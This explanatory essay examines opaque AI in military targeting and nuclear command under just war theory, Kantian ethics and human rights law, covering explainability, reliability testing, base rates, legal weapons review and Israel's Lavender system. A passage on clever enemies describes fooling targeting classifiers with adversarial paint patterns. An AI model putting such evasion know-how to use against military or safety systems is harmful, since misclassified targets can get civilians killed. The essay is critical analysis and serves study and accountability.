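# Opaque AI in lethal and nuclear decisions: can just war theory, Kantian ethics and human rights law handle it?

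## What are the three frameworks, and what kind of AI is at issue?

Armed forces now use software that learns from data to help find people and objects to attack, and some weapons choose their own targets once a soldier switches them on. Often neither the software's users nor its builders can tell why it gave a particular answer. This is called opacity, and an opaque system is called a black box.

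The moral and legal rules on killing are much older than AI, and they address human decisions, such as a soldier's decision to fire, a commander's to order a strike, or a government's to go to war. Three frameworks have done much to shape how people judge such decisions. Just war theory is a moral tradition about when war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. Kantian ethics is a general moral philosophy built on the claim that nobody may treat another person merely as a tool. Human rights law is the body of treaties and customs that protect individuals against states, including from arbitrary killing.

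### Just war theory and the law of armed conflict

Just war theory falls between pacifism, which rejects all war, and realism, which holds that morality does not apply once fighting starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the theory's conditions in two sets. *Jus ad bellum* governs the resort to war and requires a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality between the good achieved and the harm done, and the absence of any less harmful way to achieve the cause. *Jus in bello* governs conduct during war. Fighters may intentionally attack only military objectives, must keep the civilian harm they foresee in proportion to the military advantage, and must use the least harmful means feasible.

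The encyclopedia entry argues against treating these conditions as a checklist. It holds that only necessity and proportionality are strictly required, and that the other conditions help to settle whether a war or an attack meets those two. People also have to judge both in advance, before they know what their actions will bring about. The obvious way to do so is to calculate expected harm, multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing ten civilians then has an expected toll of one death. The entry warns that this method hides a number of unresolved problems, but just war theory had a place for probabilities before anyone offered to compute them by machine. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, fears that software will encourage leaders to treat a tragic choice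 as an engineering exercise. He regards just war as a contested tradition that is at its best when it remains an argument about that choice.

Just war theorists disagree mainly about who may kill whom. Michael Walzer gave the best-known statement of the traditional view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, reduces Walzer's position to three principles: combatants must target only combatants, the unintended harm they do to noncombatants must be proportionate, and combatants who obey these two rules fight permissibly whatever their side is fighting for. On this view, an invading soldier and a soldier resisting the invasion are moral equals, and each may shoot the other.

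Jeff McMahan, who leads the revisionist school, denies this. He holds that people do not lose the right not to be killed just by wearing a uniform. As a rule, it is permissible to kill a person only if he is liable, meaning that he has forfeited his protection through his own conduct. According to *The Morality and Law of War*, Walzer's critics make liability depend on a person's responsibility for contributing to a threat of unjustified harm, though they disagree about how much responsibility and how large a contribution are needed. A soldier who uses proportionate force to defend his country against an unjust invasion poses no such threat, so the invaders wrong him when they kill him.

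On Walzer's view, targeting software would have to establish whether someone is a combatant, while on McMahan's it would also have to consider that person's own responsibility and the justice of his side's cause, neither of which a camera can record. The two views differ less in practice than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* classes McMahan as a revisionist about morality but not about law, and most revisionists would, for pragmatic reasons, leave the law of war much as it is.

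That law is international humanitarian law, which consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions, their Protocols and custom. It covers roughly the same ground as *jus in bello* and binds both sides, whoever started the war. Traditionalists start from this law and try to give it moral foundations. Revisionists hold that an attack can comply with it and still be gravely wrong. Three of the law's rules come up constantly in arguments about military AI.

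Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. Soldiers may not attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, and where there is doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that nobody sees. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants them for himself, but if he means to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he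 takes part, and the two thefts could look identical from a drone.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what they could reasonably foresee, so a strike that turns out badly is not unlawful for that reason alone. Under the duty of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce harm to civilians, and they must call the attack off if the target proves not to be a military one.

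Under just war theory, a person may decide to kill only if the target is permissible, the aim is important enough to justify the harm, and there is no less harmful way to achieve that aim.

### Kantian ethics and human rights law

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out the core of his ethics in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Two of its principles bear on killing. The first is to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant thought that people can set their own aims and act on reasons, and that this gives them a dignity that nothing else can equal. The word "merely" matters because the principle allows some uses of people. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means, for example, but the driver has agreed to the arrangement and has her own purposes in it. The second principle is to act only on a rule that one could will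 everyone to follow. Many modern Kantians read it as a requirement to act on reasons that others could share.

Neither principle depends on counting deaths, which is where they differ most from weighing expected harms. On a Kantian view, a person who decides to kill must act on a reason she could offer to anyone affected, including the person she is about to kill.

Human rights law is also concerned with the individual, but it starts from a legal right. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives every human being a right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. In peacetime, police may kill intentionally only where nothing else will protect life. The right still applies in war, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that international humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary in the conduct of hostilities. A soldier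 who lawfully shoots an enemy soldier therefore does not breach the Covenant. Under human rights law, a person who decides to kill needs a lawful ground for that particular killing, and the state she acts for must be able to account for the death afterwards.

### From data to a recommendation

Much of the software at issue contains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Its developers train it on past cases, labelled with the answers they believe to be correct, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match those answers as closely as the procedure allows.

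Suppose an army wants to know which trucks on a road carry ammunition. Drone footage shows whether each truck travels at night, whether it has stopped at a known depot, and whether it moves in a convoy. A program is trained to use these features, and the training gives them weights of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.8, along with a constant of −2.5. The program adds the constant to the weights of the features a truck has, then converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A truck with all three features has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. One that travels at night and has stopped at the depot, but drives alone, has a total of 0.7 and a score of 0.67.

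The software can turn scores into recommendations only after someone sets a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8 it flags only the convoy truck as a target, and at 0.6 it flags both. A lower threshold catches more ammunition trucks but also produces more false positives, such as bakers' vans wrongly flagged as targets. The data cannot settle where to set the threshold, because that depends on a moral judgement about how bad it is to miss an ammunition truck or to flag a baker's van. Someone makes that judgement early, perhaps in an office far from the front, and an operator who sees the word "target" on a screen may know nothing about it. Unless the developers have checked the scores against what trucks really carried, in conditions like those of the current war, a score of 0.82 may not mean that 82 in 100 such trucks carry ammunition.

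The truck program predicts, in the sense that it infers from data something nobody has directly observed. Yet it is perfectly transparent, since anyone can read off why a given truck scored 0.82. Now consider a neural network that labels a tank in a photograph. The tank is in plain view, so the network only recognises it. But it does so through millions of weights arranged in layers, and in general no single weight stands for a turret or a track. Its developers can measure how often it is right without being able to say why it called this particular shape a tank. Opacity and prediction are separate features, and all four combinations are possible:

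| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises what a sensor shows | A radar rule that flags any object above a fixed speed | A neural network that labels a tank in a photograph |
| Predicts what no sensor shows | The three-weight truck score | A neural network that estimates whether a phone's owner is a fighter |

People who object to military AI often confuse opacity with the error of treating a pattern as proof, but the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a program flags a baker as a target because he drives at night and delivers to the depot, and the army kills him. Making the program transparent would not have saved him, because it worked as designed and the error was treating the pattern as proof. But if a network meant to recognise tanks has learned to respond to muddy ground, because most of its training photographs of tanks showed mud, opacity hides the fault. Renic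 similarly lists opacity separately from biased data, since a machine's errors may be no worse than a human adviser's and still be harder to locate and correct.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. A soldier can learn nothing from a readable model if the manufacturer keeps it secret. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, complains that the companies behind these weapons fiercely guard their commercial secrets.

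### Three classes of system

A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the American military. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and marks possible targets. Israel's army used similar software to nominate targets in Gaza. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that in American practice, AI may help to detect, identify and rank targets while a person keeps the authority to engage. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns that these systems can be unreliable and unpredictable, and that people may rely on them too heavily. Governments could also consult such software about whether to fight at all, for instance to estimate the odds of victory or the risk that a limited strike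 will escalate, and this is the use that worries Renic.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI. The ICRC counts landmines and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles as autonomous weapons. Military writers often sort weapons by the human's role. The human is in the loop if the weapon cannot work without human action, on the loop if they supervise and can step in, and out of the loop if neither holds. *Warfare* (2026) points out that the last two differ only in degree. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving has an off switch, but its operator may be far too slow to use it in time.

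Autonomous weapons in service typically attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present and almost always under live supervision. A reported trial near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, would differ in both its targets and its lack of supervision, though civilians may also have been absent there. The claim became public on 10 June 2026 and concerns events of about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal, ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets using onboard AI, and struck Russian soldiers without human involvement in the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says at least two people were killed.

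This account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an obvious interest in the reputation of such weapons. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial and officially says it does not field such weapons. Drones that cut their link may also leave no video feed or operator log to check, so the account could remain unverified. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, the AI found the targets, but distinguishing soldiers from civilians depended in large part on whoever drew the boundary.

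Software in nuclear command and control is a separate class because the stakes are so high and leaders may have only minutes to act. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to get warning of an attack and order a launch. In the United States it includes the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites detect the heat of missile launches. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, has said that it wants AI to help its staff interpret such data, and that humans will still decide whether to use the weapons.

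In all three classes, developers can sometimes show that an opaque system has a low error rate. An error rate describes performance over many cases, such as perhaps five of every hundred flagged trucks carrying bread. A reason concerns one case, such as flagging this truck because a scout saw the crates. A low enough error rate might satisfy some moral and legal duties, perhaps including the duty to keep expected civilian harm in proportion, since expected harm is itself an average. Other duties seem to concern the individual, including the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, the Kantian requirement of a reason one could offer to the target, and the state's duty to account for a particular death. Which duties need reasons for the individual case, and which need only a low error rate?

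## Is a reliable system enough, or must someone be able to explain its output?

An army that cannot see why a system flagged a truck can still try to measure how often the system is right, and it can ask engineers to reconstruct the reasons for the flag. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, finds that both concerns are central to the debate on military AI: a system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one demand without the other. For example, a network that identifies tanks by detecting mud does what its users expect as long as every tank is muddy.

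### Where opacity comes from

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, separates three sources of opacity. Someone may be keeping the system's workings secret, its users may lack the technical training to follow them, or the model may be too complex, and too unlike human thought, for anyone to follow. He expects military systems to suffer from all three.

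A state can address secrecy by giving cleared reviewers, though not the public, access to the system, and it can train officers who lack technical knowledge. Neither step helps with complexity, because even a trained engineer with full access cannot tell from a large network's weights why it flagged a particular truck.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, further divide complexity into opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if an expert could follow its connections but would never get through them all. It is opaque in principle if no human could follow it, for instance because nobody can say what its inner layers represent, or because it rewrites its own program while running and leaves no certain record of which code was in use. They think virtually all systems trained on large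 datasets are opaque in both ways.

Opacity also comes in degrees. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) cites a distinction between weak black boxes, where an analyst can at least roughly rank the factors that mattered, and strong ones, where even that is impossible. It adds that a system built from several models can be opaque as a whole even if engineers understand each model separately. Targeting software may well be built this way, with one model detecting vehicles, another tracking them and a third ranking them as targets.

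### What explanations can show

Engineers can avoid the problem by building a model that people can read, like the three-weight truck score, or they can keep the black box and add a second program to explain its outputs afterwards. The second program finds a simpler function that closely approximates the black box's outputs, while the black box still makes the decisions, according to Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, as reported in the medical trade publication HealthExec. For images, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the label.

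HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German defence company and a research institute, illustrates the hoped-for benefit with an invented scenario. A submarine's periscope camera picks up a fishing boat, but the classifier cannot clearly label it as military or civilian. A heat map shows that a harpoon on the boat raised the classifier's confidence in the military label. The officer can see that it is a fishing boat and discounts the harpoon. The scenario is plausible, but it is not evidence that officers under pressure use heat maps this well.

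A readable model can reveal dangers that testing misses, as a case from medicine shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied programs that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rating to decide who needed less care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct. More testing on similar records would not have exposed the danger, because those records would have contained the same pattern.

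Explanations added afterwards are less trustworthy because they can be unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe what the black box computed. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which uses a photograph of a dog and two heat maps. One map marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet the two look almost the same. An officer who saw only the husky map might well take it as proof that the network had recognised a dog, but a heat map shows only which parts of the image mattered, not how the network interpreted them.

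An explanation can also match the black box's outputs nearly all the time and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose that 98 of every 100 trucks in an army's records either stopped at the enemy depot and drove in a convoy, or did neither. The black box flags every truck that stopped at the depot. The program that explains it lists convoy driving as the reason, which fits 98 per cent of the outputs. The officers conclude that the black box will not flag a vehicle driving alone, but it does flag a baker who drives alone to make deliveries to the depot.

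*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' practical understanding of a system and make doctors and AI more accurate together. The same may be true of soldiers, and an army could test this by comparing teams that receive explanations with teams that do not. But the test would measure an average over many cases, and a team could make fewer mistakes overall while receiving a false reason for a particular strike.

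In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, expects technical progress to make AI less opaque, but he considers it unclear how much engineers have achieved so far.

### What testing can show

Suppose that testers give a targeting program *n* cases and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5 per cent likely. To find it, set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and take logarithms:

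*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean trials, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials in total if the program fails once.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means about ten errors for every 100,000 vehicles the program assesses. The share of its flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of vehicles that actually carry ammunition.

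The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 30,000 video frames from one drone flight are much closer to one trial than to 30,000, because they show the same trucks on the same road in the same light. If the frames instead come from 300 flights, the testers may have only about 300 independent trials, which gives a bound of 1 per cent.

The testers also need to know the right answers. On a firing range, they know which objects are tanks. To test a program that predicts whether a phone's owner is a fighter, they need people whose status they already know. An army is most likely to have that information about people it has captured or investigated, who may differ from the people the program will flag in the next war.

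### New conditions and clever enemies

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. A network trained and tested on photographs from the same muddy training ground can pass 30,000 tests and still fail when the ground is dry. Wood accepts that no training set covers every scenario from every angle and in every kind of weather. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and notes that these weapons use models first developed for civilian purposes.

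An enemy makes this worse because he can choose the conditions. Random testing estimates how often a failure will happen by chance. If one paint pattern in a million makes the network mistake a tank for a bus, testers will probably never find it, but an enemy who does can paint all his tanks that way. Kwik and Van Engers describe how such tricks could also harm civilians unintentionally, if a fighter who is only trying to hide causes the system to misclassify a civilian as a target. Designers can respond by making the system's behaviour partly random, so that the enemy cannot learn its patterns, or by letting it keep learning in the field, but both measures also make the system harder for its own side to predict.

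Here an explanation can improve testing. If engineers discover that the network responds to mud, they know to test it on dry ground. Otherwise they have to guess which of many possible changes in conditions will matter.

### Legal review of a changing weapon

States have a legal duty to consider these problems before a war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the treaty must conduct a formal review. But no state may use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, so every state has reason to check its new weapons.

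Kwik and Van Engers argue that the law prohibits a weapon unless it is very unlikely to behave in ways nobody could foresee. They also accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that one malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. This leaves open how low an opaque weapon's failure rate must be, a question they urge states to consider. Boothby suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses, with the highest for decisions to go to war or to use nuclear weapons.

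Reviewers can approve a weapon for limited uses, for example only at sea, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter. Boothby explains that a review normally covers the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, so the tests have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will face in those circumstances. He also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make the system go wrong, including hacking, bias and a misread instruction. Such a list is hard to produce for an opaque system. Kwik and Van Engers cite computer scientists who believe that for complex tasks, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail.

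Retraining also makes reliability harder to establish, because it produces a new version whose behaviour may differ in ways nobody can determine from its weights. A laboratory may be able to run 30,000 stored images through the new version in an afternoon, but trials with real vehicles, sensors and weather take much longer. If an army can carry out 100 independent field trials a day, 30,000 trials take 300 days. If the developers retrain the system every 30 days, each version gets only 3,000 trials, and a record of no failures then supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Wood and Rebera also warn that developers may replace a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it.

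Systems that learn during operations are harder still to review, because the weapon may have changed since it passed. Wood reports that some scholars object that such learning makes weapons deeply unpredictable, while others conclude only that reviews must become far more stringent. The simplest remedy is to freeze the model after training and repeat the review before every update, though the weapon would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

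### The case for reliability

The philosopher Wood argues that soldiers who use a weapon need above all to predict what it will do, and seldom need to explain why it does it. Soldiers have long used missiles that home in on enemy radar signals. If they know when such a missile works and when it does not, they can use it responsibly without an engineer's knowledge of it.

Wood thinks the important question is what a system would do *if* it met a given obstacle, and extensive testing may answer this even for a black box. A critic might object that no one can predict what an opaque system will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Wood considers Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but this is just as true of a soldier sent into them.

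Wood also doubts that explanations help at the moment of use. If a weapon operates out of contact, nobody can read them. If an officer supervises it, a short explanation will leave out subtle factors behind the output, and a full one will take longer to read than the battle allows. Explanations can even do harm by leading an officer to believe that he can handle any similar system, when he needs long practice with this particular one. Wood thinks they are mainly useful to the engineers who design a system and find out why it failed.

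Medicine gives some support to the view that reliability is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. They had good evidence that both drugs worked. Surgeons had a persuasive explanation for removing as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, but clinical trials eventually showed it to be false. Preferring explanations to results can lead to avoidable deaths. An army that chooses a readable program over an opaque one will kill more civilians if the readable program mistakes more bakers' vans for ammunition trucks.

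But a clinical trial is better evidence than most armies will ever have. Doctors can follow their patients and count the deaths, while an army often cannot establish whether the people it killed were fighters. An enemy can also study a system in order to defeat it, whereas bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without intending to. Even in medicine, testing is not enough to justify every kind of system. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

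### The case for explanation

Sullivan starts with the commander's duties. International humanitarian law requires her to make a reasonable and honest judgement about whether a person or object is a lawful target, and to do what is feasible to verify that judgement. He argues that she will struggle to do either if she does not know what information led the system to recommend the target or how the system weighed it. She must also take constant care to spare civilians as the situation changes, and if she never knew what a recommendation was based on, she cannot easily tell whether it is out of date.

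Military ethics also supports requiring an explanation. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that under the country's military doctrine, commanders are expected to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. A system's reliability would justify a policy of using it, but would do very little to explain why this van was a target.

The strength of Sullivan's argument depends on what the commander can check for herself. If an opaque network labels a tank in a photograph, she can look at the photograph. Wood and Rebera give a similar example, in which an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. Both the commander and the reviewer can check the output without knowing how the system reached it. But if an opaque program predicts that a driver is carrying ammunition, the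 video shows only a man in a van. The commander then needs new evidence, such as a scout's report, or at least the evidence the program relied on.

Even in this case, she needs facts she can question, and an account of the network's arithmetic is of little use to her. If she learns that the program flagged the van for visiting the depot every morning, she can ask why else a van would go there daily, and someone may suggest that it delivers bread.

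Kwik and Van Engers make the strongest legal claim against opacity. They argue that a state could violate international humanitarian law by using a fully opaque system, even though the law does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI. During development, engineers who cannot interpret a system will struggle to find its faults or show that it is safe. Before an attack, a commander must foresee the likely harm and take precautions, which requires some understanding of how the weapon will react to its surroundings. After a violation, the state must take measures to prevent a repetition, which it may be unable to do if nobody can find the cause. Human rights law adds a duty to investigate deaths.

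They illustrate the danger with the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A later inquiry found that its developers had given too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them either. A warning months earlier about the situations in which Patriot made mistakes might have done more to save the aircraft than an explanation on the operators' screens.

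This brings Kwik and Van Engers closer to Wood than their conclusions suggest. They expect a commander to have a reasonable understanding of how an algorithm will behave in the situation before her, not to audit it while lives are at stake. They think that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. Wood agrees that engineers and investigators benefit from explanations. The three still disagree about weapons that their own designers cannot explain. Wood would accept such weapons in some roles, such as combat between fighter jets, where he thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that a state can use any fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations.

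Boothby asks whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching right answers for the wrong reasons. That depends on how likely those reasons are to cause errors where the military will use the weapon. A network that responds to engine heat instead of a ship's shape may be safe enough in open water with no civilian traffic, but it could attack a ferry in a crowded port.

### Are human minds any less opaque?

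Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. In the military case, commanders routinely act on the judgement of people whose brains nobody can read, and if that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines.

Hill is responding to *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018), which points out that human decisions often depend on hunches and first impressions, so a well-groomed loan applicant may have a better chance than a scruffy one. People are also frequently wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to requiring a view of a machine's inner workings when nobody expects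 this of a judge. They would prefer machines to explain their decisions as people do to each other, in terms of beliefs and aims.

Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people do apply the double standard, demanding less transparency from humans than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the team thinks this is because people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

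A scout still differs from a classifier because he can be held to account for his explanation. Suppose he reports that a truck is carrying ammunition because he saw the crates. He cannot describe what happened in his brain, but he has made a claim that others can test. His commander can ask where he was standing and what was written on the crates. If he lied, she can punish him, and if he made an honest mistake, she can train him to look more carefully. When a classifier produces a heat map over the same truck, nobody has vouched for a claim about what the truck is carrying. Boothby similarly observes that people can identify, understand and forgive human errors, and learn from them, whereas the cause of a machine's error may remain unknown.

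This reply works best for planned strikes, where there is time to ask questions, and for inquiries afterwards. It is weaker for a soldier who fires in a split second and whose later account may be invented. Engineers can also test a machine in a way they cannot test a person, by running a frozen model again with one fact changed. They can check, for example, whether it would still have flagged the van if the van had never stopped at the depot.

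Still, the double-standard argument fails even if humans and machines are equally opaque. Armies train, restrict and investigate their soldiers because they know that human judgement is unreliable. They can reasonably demand more of a machine if they can build a better one. They also have reason to worry more about its errors. One frightened soldier may misjudge a van while the soldier next to him sees it correctly, but 500 drones with the same software are likely to share the same fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

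### Using a system that nobody fully understands

If some opaque systems will be used anyway, someone has to decide when to use them. Wood and Rebera argue that this requires practical judgement, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without deriving it from a rule. They compare a good operator to an animal handler. The handler cannot explain what goes on in a dog's brain, but she has learned from long experience to read its behaviour and notice when it is likely to make a mistake.

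Their default is still not to use an opaque system. A commander should first look for a predictable alternative or for human subordinates who can do the work. If she does not understand what mistakes the system might make, she should not use it at all. If she only partly understands them, she should limit where and for how long it operates.

They make an exception because they treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can exhaust. Suppose a commander faces a growing enemy force. She can manage the present threats, but she expects that a second front would leave her too overloaded to decide well. Her subordinates and superiors are equally stretched, and her predictable systems cannot take over enough of the work. She may then let an opaque system analyse surveillance data or shoot down incoming missiles, so that she can save her attention for decisions that need it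 more.

This is sensible advice for missile defence, where the targets are rarely people and the results are quickly visible, but it is less convincing for predictions about who is a fighter. A handler learns to read her dog because she finds out, many times a day, whether it was right. A commander who never finds out whether the people she killed were fighters can't learn to read the system this way, and her confidence in it may grow simply because nobody has told her about its mistakes. If the developers retrain it every month, she may also have to relearn it each time.

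## Can a prediction establish that a person may be attacked?

When two uniformed armies fight, a soldier can often tell by looking whom he may shoot. He usually cannot when his enemies wear ordinary clothes and live among civilians. Some armies in such wars use software to predict who is a fighter, and they must still obey the rule of distinction when they act on its predictions.

### How sure must an attacker be?

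Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every attack on an enemy without uniforms, because some doubt nearly always remains. Lawyers therefore disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information available. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

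Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates that he is a military objective.

None of these standards specifies a percentage. Some lawyers and philosophers defend a sliding scale, where an attacker needs less certainty when waiting is more dangerous. Under this view, a sentry may fire at a man who runs towards a checkpoint in a bulky vest, on evidence that would not justify bombing him in his bed. Planned strikes require high certainty on this scale, because the attackers usually have time to check.

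Lawyers also disagree about what an attacker must be sure of. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only temporarily, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains, but members of an armed group's military wing lose it for longer. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits this longer loss to members whose continuing function is to fight, so a group's recruiters and financiers keep their protection. The United States treats membership itself as enough. Developers who train a program to find "fighters" have to choose between these definitions, at least when they decide which past cases to label as fighters.

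### When fighters are rare

The numbers in this example are invented. A territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 3 per cent. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 19,400 | 46,400 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 950,600 | 953,600 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

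The program is right about 977,600 people, which makes it about 98 per cent accurate. But the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is only

27,000 / (27,000 + 19,400) ≈ 0.58

so the program is wrong about 42 per cent of the people it flags. It wrongly flags only a small share of the civilians, but there are so many civilians that even a small share is a large number of people. Overall accuracy is close to meaningless here, since a program that called every adult a civilian would be 97 per cent accurate.

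The same program's flags would be right far more often in a camp where 500 of 1,000 adults are fighters. It would flag 450 fighters and 10 civilians, so only about 2 per cent of its flags would be wrong. An army that tested it in the camp and then used it in a city would badly overestimate how often its flags were right.

A second check can remove most of these errors. Suppose analysts compare each of the 46,400 names with a different source of intelligence, which also confirms 90 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians. That leaves 24,300 fighters and 388 civilians, so civilians make up less than 2 per cent of the list. This works only if the two sources make unrelated mistakes. A fighter's cousin who phones him often and also visits his house might look suspicious in both.

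None of this depends on opacity, since a fully readable program with the same error rates would flag just as many civilians.

### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza. Two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, later described three systems that Israel's army used to find targets there.

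The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates lists of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, who divided the army's targets into four groups: ordinary military targets such as weapons stores; tunnels; high-rises and public buildings, which the army calls "power targets"; and the family homes of suspected operatives. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the army said the Gospel had helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven.

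Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, cites six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said the Lavender software uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives, and it searches the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes such a machine. It lists features that could raise a person's score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

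Human Rights Watch (2024), an advocacy organisation, says the technique is probably positive-unlabelled learning. The developers label some people as militants but don't label anyone as a confirmed civilian. The program then estimates which of the unlabelled people resemble the militants. The organisation considers this inadequate for identifying lawful targets, because most of the guesses go unconfirmed and the features that raise suspicion need not be threatening or illegal.

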